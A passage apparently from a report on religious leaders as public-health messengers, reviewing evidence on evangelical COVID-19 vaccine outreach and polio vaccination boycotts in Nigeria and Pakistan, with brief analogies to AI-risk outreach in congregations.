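| Belief that Collins shares my values | 14.2 | 12.1 to 16.3 |
| Trust in Collins | 8.4 | 6.1 to 10.7 |
| Willingness to encourage others to get the vaccine | 1.7 | 0.3 to 3.1 |
| Intention to get the vaccine | 1.5 | 0.2 to 2.7 |

The effect on trust was nearly six times the effect on intention. Even if every point of stated intention led to a vaccination, the religious material would have added only one or two vaccinations per 100 people. The researchers did not track who got vaccinated. Effects were larger among more religious participants, whom such outreach most needs to reach.

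Collins overstated the study's findings. According to Baptist Standard's *Francis Collins*, he told reporters he was "pretty astounded" by the results and concluded that people will not accept something as true unless they hear it from someone they trust. But trust rose substantially in the experiment while intention to get vaccinated hardly changed, which suggests that distrust of the expert was only a small part of what kept people from getting the vaccine.

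Chu and colleagues argue that the religious material worked by convincing people that Collins shared their values. In their statistical analysis, shared values account for a 3.4-point rise in intention to get vaccinated, more than twice the material's total effect of 1.5 points. Taken literally, this means the material also put people off in some other way, cancelling over half of the gain. A simpler explanation is that the analysis overstates the role of values. The researchers randomly assigned the religious material but not people's belief that Collins shared their values, and those already inclined to get the vaccine may have been more willing to see him as similar to themselves.

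The comparison group also saw Collins recommend the vaccine, so the experiment measured what his religion added to his advice. It could not measure the effect of the advice itself, or of hearing it from a pastor. Congregants might likewise trust an AI researcher of their own religion more than an outsider, yet few might act on the researcher's advice. Greater trust could still help if the aim is understanding, but Chu and colleagues did not test whether people learned more from a speaker they trusted.

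### Messages tailored to identity

*Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* (Reddinger, Levine and Charness, 2022) tested a wider range of appeals in April 2021. The 2,621 unvaccinated participants each belonged to at least one of five groups: Black, Latino, conservative, religious or parents. Everyone read ten messages about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine, and the researchers randomly tailored some of them to the reader's groups. Religious participants might read that the Bible tells us to care for the most vulnerable, that vaccination would let them attend church safely, or that they could get the vaccine at their place of worship. White Protestants might see an endorsement from Rick Warren.

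Each additional tailored message raised the share of people who said they were "highly likely" to get the vaccine by about a third of a percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero. By a rough calculation from the published interval, the largest plausible effect is about 1.5 points per message, or seven points for someone who received five. The researchers can therefore rule out a large benefit, but a smaller one that would still be useful remains possible. They found no clear benefit in any of the five groups, including religious people.

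They also compared endorsers among conservatives who were neither Black nor Latino. Warren did about as well as Donald Trump, though the estimate is imprecise. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, did significantly worse than Trump, and the paper says his endorsement reduced conservatives' intention to get the vaccine. The experiment cannot show this because every participant saw an endorsement. Conservatives who saw Fauci's might have been just as reluctant without one. The paper also says only Fauci differed significantly from Trump, but its results show that the Pope did too, among the conservative Catholics who saw his endorsement.

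### A bishop, a senator and a doctor

The most favourable evidence for clergy as messengers comes from South Dakota. For *The Messenger Matters*, Viskupič and Wiltse surveyed 709 unvaccinated voters there in April 2021. Most read the same paragraph recommending the vaccine, randomly attributed to a Lutheran bishop, to John Thune, a Republican senator from the state, or to the president of the state medical association. A comparison group read about an ice hockey team instead. Participants then rated their interest in getting the vaccine from 1 to 5. The paper's supplement gives the average ratings for the 596 people in the analysis.

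| Text shown | Everyone (596) | Evangelicals (230) | Republicans (346) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey | 1.86 | 1.39 | 1.66 |
| Vaccine message from the senator | 1.77 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Vaccine message from the doctor | 1.97 | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| Vaccine message from the bishop | 2.32 | 2.08 | 1.81 |

Across the whole sample, only the bishop's message raised interest in vaccination significantly above the comparison group. *For some people, religious leaders might be most effective*, an article by Viskupič and Wiltse for general readers, describes the result as a 12% greater likelihood of getting vaccinated. However, the question measured interest, and the 12% appears to be the 0.46-point gain divided by the scale's four-point range.

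Measuring the messenger's effect requires comparing the bishop's message with the doctor's, because a comparison with the hockey text also includes the effect of the advice. The average for the bishop's message was 0.35 points higher than for the doctor's. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so chance could explain the difference. The bishop's message clearly outperformed the senator's. Among evangelicals, the doctor's message also raised interest significantly, and the bishop's lead over the doctor was even smaller.

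Republicans hardly responded to any messenger. The largest increase was among Democrats, but the four groups included only 35 Democrats in total, so a few people may account for much of the overall result. The bishop was also an unusual messenger for evangelicals because her denomination, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, is a mainline Protestant church despite its name, and many evangelicals would disagree with its theology. If evangelicals responded to her anyway, general respect for clergy may matter more than a shared tradition.

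The doctor's message may also have backfired, since Viskupič and Wiltse found that people who read it were 9% less likely than the comparison group to seek more information about vaccines. Other audiences preferred doctors. For *Factors Influencing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake among Spanish-Speaking Pregnant People*, Sanchez, Martel and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 pregnant or recently pregnant women in the rural West, most of them Catholic. The women rated advertisements with faith leaders significantly below those with doctors, although the researchers had expected them to respond best to the ones with faith leaders.

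These experiments suggest that religious messengers have small and inconsistent effects on what people say they will do. They do not show that the evangelicals in the PRRI survey were wrong about themselves, because those evangelicals were thinking of their own religious community, which could drive them to the clinic or answer their questions over several weeks. Participants in the experiments only saw a stranger's message on a screen for a few minutes.

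### Why most evangelical clergy said little

Few evangelical pastors encouraged vaccination. In September 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed 6,485 American adults. Nortey and Lipka report in *Most Americans Who Go to Religious Services ... Would Trust Their Clergy's Advice* that 73% of evangelical churchgoers said their clergy had not said much about vaccination either way, 21% said their clergy had encouraged it, and 4% said their clergy had discouraged it. Among churchgoers in historically Black Protestant churches, 64% said their clergy had encouraged it.

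Worshippers may forget a brief remark or miss the service at which the pastor made it, so fewer pastors were probably silent than worshippers' answers suggest. Still, evangelicals were a third as likely as Black Protestants to remember being encouraged to get vaccinated, and forgetfulness is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Political division is a better explanation. Nearly six in ten Democratic churchgoers had heard their clergy encourage vaccination, compared with 24% of Republicans. The sociologist Scott Thumma discussed how politics shaped church leaders' positions in BYUradio's *Politics Has Been the Primary Driver of Pandemic Positions* (2021). Pastors of divided churches feared losing members if they took a side, and they could see the backlash against evangelicals who publicly supported vaccination. Jamie Aten, who had started a petition in support of vaccination and ran the Wheaton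 College institute that hosted Collins's webinar, received threats. Supporters of the evangelist Franklin Graham attacked him for recommending the vaccine.

Pew did not survey clergy, so its figures cannot show how many stayed silent for this reason. Some may have thought giving medical advice was not their job. A general dislike of politics in church explains less of the silence, since 47% of evangelicals thought churches should express views on social and political questions, compared with 29% of all adults.

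National leaders recognised the problem. At the webinar, Moore advised pastors to be patient with hesitant members without letting what someone had read online dictate what the rest of the church did. Stetzer suggested that pastors who were uncomfortable preaching about the vaccine could post a photograph of themselves getting it. These approaches take less effort and are less divisive than a sermon, but they are probably also easier to ignore.

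Deseret News' *The problem with focusing on anti-vax pastors* (2021) suggested that health officials might gain more by approaching the many silent clergy than by arguing with the few who opposed the vaccine. Because silent clergy outnumbered opponents, this approach could have reached more people. But it would have raised vaccination only if the pastors it persuaded then persuaded their members, and the experiments give little reason to expect a large effect. Some pastors may also have been right that speaking about the vaccine would split their churches.

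### Did advice from clergy discourage vaccination?

In the same month as Pew's survey, Guidry and colleagues found that evangelicals who had turned to religious leaders for information were less likely to have had the vaccine. Each step up a four-step scale of how much they had done so, from "not at all" to "a lot", was associated with 58% lower odds of vaccination, after adjustment for age, education, beliefs about the vaccine and other characteristics. The VCU News headline, *Evangelical Christians were less likely to get COVID-19 vaccine after conversations* (2022), made it sound as though the conversations had discouraged people from getting vaccinated.

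The survey does not show that consulting clergy made people less likely to get vaccinated. People who planned to have the vaccine as soon as they could had little reason to ask a pastor about it, while those with doubts had more to discuss. Others may already have decided against it and sought out a pastor they expected to agree. In either case, consulting clergy would be associated with being unvaccinated even if the conversation had no effect on the decision. The researchers did adjust for beliefs about the vaccine's benefits and drawbacks, but they measured those beliefs at the same time as vaccination, and a few survey questions cannot capture every doubt that might send someone to a pastor.

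Guidry and colleagues also did not ask what the religious leaders had advised. The correlation would be more worrying if most had argued against the vaccine, but only 4% of the evangelicals in Pew's survey said their clergy had discouraged vaccination. Some pastors may have spoken more frankly in private.

The study also found that, among unvaccinated people, those whose doctor had raised the subject were much less likely to plan to get the vaccine than to refuse it. Guidry and colleagues suggest that doctors had tried and failed to persuade unwilling patients, not that they caused the refusals. The same reasoning could apply to clergy, but the paper instead suggests that seeking personal advice from evangelical leaders may have counteracted efforts to promote vaccination.

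The sample is also unusual, as only 40.5% had received a dose, well below the two-thirds Pew had found among white evangelicals a few weeks earlier. To measure how pastors' advice affects vaccination, researchers would need to ask people about their intentions before they consult anyone, record the advice and then check who gets vaccinated. Better still, they could randomly choose which pastors to approach, as researchers did with imams in Pakistan.

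### Megan Basham's charge

In early February 2022, the journalist Megan Basham accused Collins and his evangelical partners of turning churches into an outlet for the government. Her article, *How The Federal Government Used Evangelical Leaders To Spread Covid Propaganda*, appeared in The Daily Wire, a conservative news and opinion site. She called Collins "Caesar's agent" and said that pastors and editors had lent him their credibility without questioning what he told them.

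This in effect accuses an outside body of co-opting congregations' trust for its own purposes. The charge reached readers who were not against vaccination, including a columnist in The American Conservative who said he was no "anti-vaxxer" but found the article disturbing. Basham herself allowed that officials' statements about the vaccines might be accurate and worth passing on to Christians. She objected to how the leaders cooperated with Collins, what they left out and how they used religion. These objections need separate answers because the evidence for each differs.

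### Hidden coordination

Most of the cooperation Basham described was public. Her evidence is mostly podcasts, livestreams and webinars in which Collins appeared as head of the NIH. One of them, with Rick Warren, was openly a broadcast for the Department of Health and Human Services. She does not report that officials paid or pressured the pastors.

The main exception is an "off-the-record" meeting between Collins and "key faith leaders", which Warren mentioned during their interview. Basham infers the meeting's purpose from how similar Collins's later appearances were. But she doesn't report what anyone said at the meeting, and leaders who agreed with him could have produced similar interviews without a plan. Church members could still reasonably ask about a private meeting on a public campaign.

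Basham also writes that Stetzer's centre at Wheaton partnered with the Biden administration and would work with the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to launch a website of COVID-19 resources for clergy. Broadview's *Ed Stetzer* instead lists Warren's Saddleback Church and Wheaton's Humanitarian Disaster Institute as partners in the launch. Both accounts could be right if the government joined a site that churches had already started, but then it would be misleading to call the site the government's creation.

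The evidence shows real cooperation, mostly in the open, but it is less clear who controlled the message. Pastors could refuse to take part, and most evangelical clergy stayed silent. However, the broadcasts mainly presented Collins's views to congregations and gave them little chance to shape the advice.

### Dissenting experts

The complaint about dissenting experts has stronger evidence behind it, at least against Collins. In October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and colleagues from Harvard and Oxford published the Great Barrington Declaration, which opposed lockdowns and called for focused protection of the most vulnerable. In a private email to Fauci, Collins called Bhattacharya and his colleagues "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "swift and devastating takedown" of their argument, according to The Daily Wire's *How Church Leaders Aligned With Fauci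 To Discredit Experts*.

Many public health specialists thought the proposal was dangerous, and Collins was entitled to say so. But the email shows him trying to discredit a rival view at a time when he was asking Christians to trust him as a fair guide to the science. Bhattacharya was also a Christian and had served as an elder of his Presbyterian church. Hearing two Christian scientists disagree about lockdowns might have taught church members more about the state of the evidence than hearing only one of them.

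Collins was also too certain about where the virus came from. In 2020 he said "with great confidence" that the virus had arisen naturally, and some of his evangelical partners treated talk of a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory. Stetzer even told Christians to repent of spreading the idea. Officials and scientists later considered a leak a possibility worth investigating.

The case against the pastors is weaker. Basham accepts that they could not have known about Collins's private discussions. The BioLogos statement came out in August 2020, two months before the Declaration, so its signatories cannot have meant to reject it. Bhattacharya had already published articles against lockdowns, however. The Daily Wire calls the statement "Love Your Neighbor, Get the Shot", but Religion News Service's *2,500 evangelicals sign pandemic statement warning* shows that its title in 2020 was "A Christian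 Statement on Science for Pandemic Times". The signatories accepted that "thoughtful Christians may disagree on public policy", but they also told readers to listen to Fauci and promised to counter misinformation, without explaining how a pastor should tell misinformation from a minority view among scientists.

Basham added that Collins did not share the values of many evangelicals. Under him the NIH had funded research using tissue from aborted fetuses, and he had called himself an ally of gay and transgender people. This affects the case for using his faith to build trust, though it has no bearing on whether the vaccines worked. Participants in Chu and colleagues' study learned that he trusted in Jesus, but not that he held views many of them would reject. Part of the rise in trust might disappear once an audience learned about those views, and some people might feel misled by the pastors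 who vouched for him.

### Public health policy as a religious duty

A campaign could go wrong by telling believers that God requires them to follow a disputed policy, even if it were fully open and gave dissenting experts a fair hearing. Warren said in his broadcast with Collins that "wearing a mask is the great commandment: love your neighbor as yourself". Bhattacharya objected to similar language about vaccination because it implies that someone who declines is sinning.

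The argument from love of neighbour is legitimate in itself. A Christian has a reason to do something that protects other people and is only a small burden, and a pastor may say so. But the argument depends on whether the action does protect others, and the facts about COVID-19 were uncertain and changed. The vaccines at first made people less likely to catch and pass on the virus, but this protection faded within months and was weaker against later variants. Protection against severe illness lasted longer. Bhattacharya said it was factually wrong to call vaccination an act of love that protects others. That was an overstatement for early 2021, but by 2022 the neighbour argument was much weaker than when Collins first made it. The evidence for cloth masks had been thin from the beginning.

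Scientists who change their advice can explain that they have learned more, but a pastor who has called the old advice a commandment has a harder time correcting it, because members may wonder what else he has wrongly presented as God's will. An appeal on AI risk could face the same objection if it turned a duty to protect others into a duty to support a particular law.

### The replies

Collins did not answer Basham's charges point by point. Stetzer, Keller, Wright, Warren and Moore did not respond when The Daily Wire asked whether they had changed their minds about Collins, and neither the NIH nor BioLogos immediately answered The Roys Report's request for comment. BioLogos canceled an interview with Collins that Basham had arranged on another subject, citing the "tone and claims" of her article.

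In interviews that week, Collins conceded that officials had communicated poorly, but not that they had acted wrongly. Hallowell (2022), in *Ex-NIH Director Francis Collins Reveals What He Believes the Government Got Wrong*, quotes him as saying that officials had not properly explained early on that their recommendations might change. He also said he worried every day about being wrong and harming people's faith. In a separate interview he asked himself, "Have I failed in my role as a public communicator?" He blamed misinformation and political division for much of the resistance, and cited estimates that more than 100,000 people had died because they refused the vaccine.

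Deborah Haarsma, the president of BioLogos, thought the slogan "trust the science" had been a mistake, because many Christians heard it as a demand to trust science instead of God. Her point and Collins's admission about changing advice partly answer the objection to making policy a religious duty, but they don't address the private effort to discredit other scientists.

Other evangelicals disagreed about how serious the affair was. Jay Richards, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, called on the pastors to apologise. The commentator Erick Erickson said the article had disturbed him, then asked Christians to stop fighting among themselves. A doctor pointed out on social media that medical workers in churches across the country had given the same advice as Collins, so members had not depended on him alone.

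### Trust in clergy afterwards

Basham wrote that the leaders had "shipwrecked their own reputations", but her article does not measure this. The survey experiments cannot test her claim either. Chu and colleagues measured trust in Collins within minutes of the video. They did not later ask participants whether they still trusted their own pastors, and neither did Reddinger and colleagues or Viskupič and Wiltse.

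Pew's survey gives only indirect evidence. In September 2021, before Basham's article, 61% of regular worshippers had at least a fair amount of confidence in their clergy's guidance on the vaccine, compared with 60% for public health officials and 84% for their own doctors. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of all adults who wanted churches to keep out of politics rose from 63% to 70%. The pandemic may have contributed, but so may the 2020 election and the arguments over racial justice. The share who thought religious organisations do more good than harm hardly changed.

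National averages could also hide a serious loss of trust in particular churches. To find it, researchers would have to survey members about their trust in their own pastor before he spoke about the vaccine and again a year or two later, and compare their answers with those of members whose pastor had stayed silent. They would also have to trace members who had left, since those who lost the most trust would be the least likely to still be attending at the second survey.

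## Polio vaccination in northern Nigeria and Pakistan: boycott, deception and repair

Nobody measured whether American pastors lost their members' trust because of Collins's campaign. Distrust of polio vaccination is better documented, because health workers count refusals and paralysed children. In 2003, leaders in northern Nigeria stopped vaccination because of a false claim. In 2011, Pakistanis learned that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had used a vaccination campaign as cover for spying.

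Polio is a virus that paralyses about one infected child in 200, so a single case of paralysis usually means many unseen infections. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, an international partnership, has tried to eliminate it since 1988, largely by sending vaccinators door to door with oral vaccine drops.

### The boycott in Kano

In July 2003 an emir, one of northern Nigeria's traditional Muslim rulers, told a meeting of Muslim organisations that his people feared the vaccine was a way of reducing the Muslim population. Some senior emirs dismissed the idea. But Datti Ahmed, a doctor in Kano who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, told reporters that his council suspected the vaccine contained HIV and drugs that cause infertility. According to *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013), five states then suspended vaccination. Four resumed within a few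 months, but Kano took about a year.

*What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) quotes Ahmed as blaming "evildoers from America and their Western allies". Kano's government argued that losing up to ten children to polio was a lesser evil than making perhaps millions of girls infertile. That reasoning holds if the vaccine causes infertility, so its persuasiveness depended on whether people believed that claim.

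Kano's leaders had a political reason to keep the dispute going. In April 2003 Olusegun Obasanjo, a born-again Christian from the south, had won re-election as president against Muhammadu Buhari, a northern Muslim. Kano's new governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, belonged to Buhari's party and had campaigned with the support of Ahmed's council. The federal government ran the vaccination campaign, so stopping it embarrassed Obasanjo.

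It is less clear whether the leaders created the fear or followed it. *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria* (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009) reports the view of the American ambassador at the time that leaders gave in, somewhat reluctantly, to a popular fear they could not control. Another source, who had worked closely with the polio programme, thought most people were sincerely worried but that the leaders encouraged the fear for political reasons. Both accounts could be right, because leaders can exploit a fear they did not start.

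### Why people believed it

Many people in Kano already had a reason to distrust foreign medicine. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, on children there. According to Jegede, five of the 100 children given Trovan died, as did six of the 100 given the standard drug, so the deaths do not suggest that Trovan was more dangerous. Pfizer was accused of experimenting on sick children without proper approval or their parents' informed consent.

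A Nigerian government panel concluded that Pfizer had run an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug", but its report was still secret when The Washington Post obtained it in 2006. Pfizer denied putting any patient at risk. Thirty families sued the company in New York in 2001. Ghinai and colleagues write that court proceedings in April 2003 brought the case back into the news, three months before the boycott. Ahmed cited the trial when he called for vaccination to stop.

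As with Tuskegee, distrust spread well beyond the original study. *A Systematic Review of Factors That Influence Parents’ Views and Practices* quotes a Nigerian parent who remembered the Trovan study as a test of a meningitis vaccine, although Trovan was an antibiotic.

People had other grounds for suspicion. In the 1980s the federal government had set a limit of four children per woman, and some Nigerians thought vaccination served the same policy. The American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq looked to many like attacks on Muslims. Strangers were bringing free medicine to healthy children in a region where clinics often lacked basic drugs. One emir asked why Nigerian children should have an oral vaccine that American children no longer received. The question was fair, though it had a reasonable answer. Wealthier countries had switched to an injected vaccine partly because the oral one contains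 a live, weakened virus that in rare cases causes paralysis.

In 2015 Kenya's Catholic bishops called for a boycott of polio vaccination, also claiming that the vaccine contained hormones that cause infertility, but their boycott failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops* attributes the different outcome in northern Nigeria to the region's history, including the Pfizer trial and the low use of modern health services. Two countries are too few to confirm that explanation, but Kenya shows that a call from religious leaders isn't always enough to stop vaccination.

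### Polio at home and abroad

Nigeria recorded 202 polio cases in 2002 and 1,143 in 2006, according to Ghinai and colleagues. The boycott does not explain all of the increase, because Kano resumed vaccination in 2004. Some parents were still refusing the vaccine, and the health service was weak. In 2003 only 4% of children in the north had received a full course of routine vaccinations.

Polio's spread abroad is easier to attribute to Nigeria because scientists can trace a strain through its genes. Kaufmann and Feldbaum write that the disease reached 20 countries and cost more than $500 million to control. Jegede reports that the Nigerian strain spread through west and central Africa in 2004, then reached Yemen, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia in 2005, probably with pilgrims or migrant workers. The strain paralysed more than 1,500 children.

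### Who did the testing

In October 2003 the federal government sent vaccine samples to laboratories abroad. Ahmed's council rejected the committee in charge because the council did not think Muslims were properly represented on it. The government then appointed a second committee with members from another Muslim organisation, but the council rejected that too and demanded its own nominees.

In February 2004 the government agreed to testing in a Muslim country and sent state and religious representatives to observe tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia. Haruna Kaita, a Nigerian professor of pharmacy who led the team in India, reported traces of the hormone oestrogen. The polio initiative blamed impurities in the water used for the test and said even the amounts he reported would be harmless. Kaita rejected this explanation, and years later told Ghinai and colleagues that the polio authorities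 had treated a scientific disagreement as a religious and political one.

Kano's own team returned satisfied with an Indonesian manufacturer, and the state agreed to resume vaccination in July 2004 using its vaccine. Kaufmann and Feldbaum report that Nigeria had already been using Indonesian vaccine for years before the boycott. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, quietly redirected shipments so that Kano's leaders could say they had obtained a safer product. The arrangement got children vaccinated sooner, but it was risky because parents who learned that the "safer" vaccine was nothing new might reasonably have suspected officials of misleading them about other things too.

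The governor was also under pressure from several directions. The United Nations sent Ibrahim Gambari, a Nigerian diplomat whose father was a northern emir, to talk to Ahmed and the northern leaders. Islamic authorities abroad issued rulings in favour of vaccination. The Sultan of Sokoto, northern Nigeria's most senior Muslim leader, at first refused to comment, but in March 2004 he declared the vaccine safe and led vaccination drives. A World Health Organization (WHO) official suggested that Shekarau set up a panel of paediatricians to recommend resuming vaccination, and later persuaded him to vaccinate his own daughter in public. American officials lobbied too, although some feared open pressure from Washington would confirm the rumours.

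Pilgrims to Mecca also faced possible compulsory vaccination. A Saudi rule would be hard to explain as a Western plot, and an imam in Kano State told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that people there now accepted the vaccine because they had to make the pilgrimage. It is less certain that this influenced the governor. WHO published its advice on vaccinating travellers in August 2004, after he had agreed to resume vaccination, so the prospect of a Saudi rule could have influenced him only through earlier warnings. Kaufmann and Feldbaum conclude that no single action explains the end of the boycott.

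### Rulers, imams and free clinics

Some parents still refused the vaccine after the boycott ended. *From Intense Rejection to Advocacy* (Nasir, Aliyu and colleagues, 2014) describes how the federal health agency began training imams in 2010 in areas with polio or many refusals. Traditional rulers helped recruit the imams, including some who had opposed the vaccine. The imams attended weekly sessions for ten weeks, watched interviews with polio survivors and received 13 written sermons that they could use, change or rewrite. Each was asked to pass the message on to at least five others.

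There is little evidence that this worked. In Sokoto State in mid-2013, teams of clerics, doctors, polio survivors and entertainers visited more than 3,256 households that had refused the vaccine, and vaccinators reached more than 7,825 children. Nasir and colleagues do not report how many households still refused. Four of these researchers were also on the team that ran the programme.

They also point to a drop in Nigeria's polio cases, but the training can explain little of it. Cases fell from 384 in 2009 to 21 in 2010, the year the agency formed the team, and had risen again to 122 by 2012. Nasir and colleagues suggest that an attack on vaccinators in Kano caused the rise, but the news report they cite dates from February 2013.

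In *Assessment of unmet needs to address noncompliant households*, Iyal, Shuaib and colleagues (2018) found that the number of households refusing polio vaccination in Kaduna State fell by 79%, from 16,331 in September 2013 to 3,394 in May 2016. Religious and traditional leaders spoke to parents during this period, but the state also opened temporary clinics with free consultations and medicines, recruited young people to the vaccination teams and gave children sweets and milk. The study had no comparison area, so nobody can tell which of these measures helped or how far refusals would have fallen anyway.

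The free clinics at least responded to what parents had asked for. When fieldworkers asked refusing households what they wanted alongside vaccination, a quarter said free medical consultations and a fifth said free or cheaper drugs. Many did not see polio as a priority while the government left more basic needs unmet. Organisers who come to a congregation only to discuss AI risk may hear a similar complaint if members are more worried about rent or schools.

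Studies differ on whether imams or traditional rulers are more persuasive. In Kaduna, 28% of refusing households said they would trust religious leaders to convince them, compared with 15% for traditional leaders. But in the city of Sokoto, Mohammed, Sabitu and colleagues (2014) interviewed 34 household heads who had refused the vaccine and then accepted it, for *Characteristics of persons refusing oral polio vaccine during the immunization plus days*. Of these, 21 said traditional rulers had convinced them and only five named religious leaders. The Sokoto sample is tiny, but its members had already accepted the vaccine, while the Kaduna households were predicting what would convince them. UNICEF data cited in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Nigeria continues to intensify efforts against polio* also suggest that traditional leaders readily resolved a third of refusals in high-risk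 states. Rulers have political as well as religious authority, so some parents may have obeyed without being persuaded.

Leaders could also lose that authority. *The Final Push for Polio Eradication* warns that as leaders receive more money for promoting the vaccine, people will increasingly see them as agents of a government they distrust. It recommends also working with smaller groups, such as village health committees.

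Suspicion of vaccines persisted almost two decades after the boycott. A Nigerian doctor interviewed 21 Muslim leaders and one Christian leader between December 2022 and January 2023 for *Religious leaders' perspectives on childhood immunization in Bauchi State, Nigeria* (Abubakar, Bertozzi and colleagues, 2026). Most said that vaccination was compatible with their religion, and several described how they or their colleagues had come to accept it after religious discussion. But they still heard rumours about infertility. One said that people saw a "hidden agenda" in free medicine brought to healthy households, and another said that people asked why vaccines were free when the hospital had no drugs.

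The leaders may have sounded more supportive than they were, because the researchers chose them from a list kept by the state health agency and interviewed them in the office of an immunisation project. The study also did not measure vaccination. In a 2024 survey, only 22.5% of Bauchi children aged 12 to 23 months had received every vaccine on the national schedule. Refusal probably explains only part of this low coverage, since the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Leading the Way to a Polio-Free Nigeria* says that fewer than 1% of caregivers nationally refuse the polio vaccine. Preaching cannot solve problems such as distant clinics or vaccine shortages.

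### A sham campaign in Abbottabad

Pakistan's Taliban were also spreading the rumour that polio vaccine sterilised Muslims when the CIA used a vaccination campaign as cover for an intelligence operation, which gave the Taliban a true accusation to add. In 2010 the agency suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with a sample from his sister, who had died in Boston. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run the campaign, which offered hepatitis B vaccine.

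Afridi hired health workers who did not know the real purpose. They began in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011, then moved to the wealthy suburb where the compound was. A nurse reportedly got inside the compound, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian exposed the scheme on 11 July. As far as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann know, the vaccine was safe.

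The Taliban used the news in sermons and on illegal radio stations. In June 2012 they issued a religious ruling that cited Afridi's case as proof that polio workers could be spies. One father did not have his son vaccinated that year after a local cleric announced over a loudspeaker that the vaccine was bad for children. The boy was later paralysed by polio. In 2020, imams used the same kind of loudspeaker to spread COVID-19 advice.

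### Estimating the fall in vaccination

Comparing vaccination before and after July 2011 would also capture the effects of other changes, so Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. Suppose vaccination fell by 10 percentage points in districts where many people sympathised with the Taliban, and by 1 point elsewhere. The 9-point difference is the estimated effect, provided that both kinds of district would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

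The researchers had no direct measure of sympathy for the Taliban in every district, so they used the vote for a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election. They measured exposure to the news by children's dates of birth. Parents mostly decide about the first polio dose within three months of a birth, so the researchers treated children born after July 2011 as fully exposed and those born before March 2011 as unexposed, and left out those born in between. For the measles vaccine, which children receive later, the unexposed group was born before July 2010.

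The table shows how much further vaccination fell for each one-standard-deviation increase in the Islamist vote. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| First dose | Children with the dose on their card | Extra fall, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 | 1.9 to 9.7 |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
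| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 | 2.3 to 8.5 |

In the journal version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022) compare districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of Islamist support. Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in the high-support districts relative to the low-support ones, depending on the vaccine. For polio, the relative fall was roughly 11 percentage points. These figures measure the difference between the two groups of districts, not the fall across Pakistan as a whole, and the method would miss any fall that was equal everywhere.

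The main assumption looks reasonable, because vaccination had not been falling faster in Islamist districts before the news broke. A shortage of vaccinators is an unlikely explanation, because the number of vaccination drives changed similarly in those districts and elsewhere. Fear of Taliban violence also seems an unlikely explanation, because controlling for local fighting did not change the result.

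The measure of vaccination is weaker. The researchers counted a dose only if an interviewer saw it on the child's card, to avoid relying on parents' memories. But only 3.6% of parents said their child had never had the polio vaccine, and that share was lower in the later survey. Some parents probably gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted, and some children may have had drops at the door that nobody recorded. The estimate is therefore more reliable for recorded doses than for whether children received any vaccine.

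Polio cases provide a separate check. After the deception was exposed, districts had about 0.8 more cases a year for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, an increase nearly equal to the average district's yearly count. But this estimate rests on only four years of data, and the researchers had to count all of 2011 as after the news.

The propaganda seems to have done more damage than the news of the CIA's scheme. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the scheme widely, but vaccination fell further in districts where more people ignored or distrusted those media, and in districts where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news from religious leaders. Polio vaccination fell by about three points more among girls than among boys for each standard deviation, as one would expect if parents believed the rumour about sterilising girls. The evidence on news sources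 is only suggestive, because it comes from a 2013 survey, taken after the propaganda had begun.

### Proof against a false claim and a true one

A laboratory can test what is in a vaccine, so evidence could answer the Nigerian suspicion. The first tests did not, because Ahmed's council did not accept the people in charge of them. Kano accepted a result only after its own delegates had watched the testing and chosen the supplier. This suggests that doubters need a say in who does the checking, even when the science is sound from the start. It is not strong proof, because the governor may already have wanted to end the boycott and used the tests to justify doing so.

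In Pakistan, testing the vaccine would not have addressed the deception, because the CIA had lied about why the vaccinators had come. Parents had no way to check whether the next team was working for an intelligence agency. The White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. But the pledge came from the agency that had lied, and outsiders cannot inspect a secret service to check whether it is complying.

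The pledge also came too late to explain the first signs of recovery. The fall in vaccination was already smaller among children born after mid-2012, but the pledge came only after American public health deans sent a protest letter in January 2013. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that religious leaders may have helped. From mid-2012, vaccinators carried religious rulings and videos explaining that the vaccine was safe and permitted in Islam. Nobody tested whether these changed parents' minds. If they did, it was without disproving the charge of spying, perhaps because the false rumours about sterility had been the bigger obstacle.

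A congregation could doubt both the evidence and the motives of a group that brings it claims about AI. If members question the technical evidence, the group can invite them to choose their own expert to check it. Doubts about motives are harder to answer once they arise, so the group should say at the outset who is paying and what it wants from the congregation. If members later discovered a hidden purpose, they would have been right to be suspicious, even if the technical claims were accurate.

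## Two papal encyclicals: climate change in 2015 and AI in 2026

Parents in Nigeria and Pakistan could protect a child from polio by accepting vaccine drops at the door, but a family can do almost nothing by itself about climate change. Its emissions are a tiny share of the world's total, so the main remedies are laws, taxes and treaties, which most people can influence only by voting, campaigning or persuading others.

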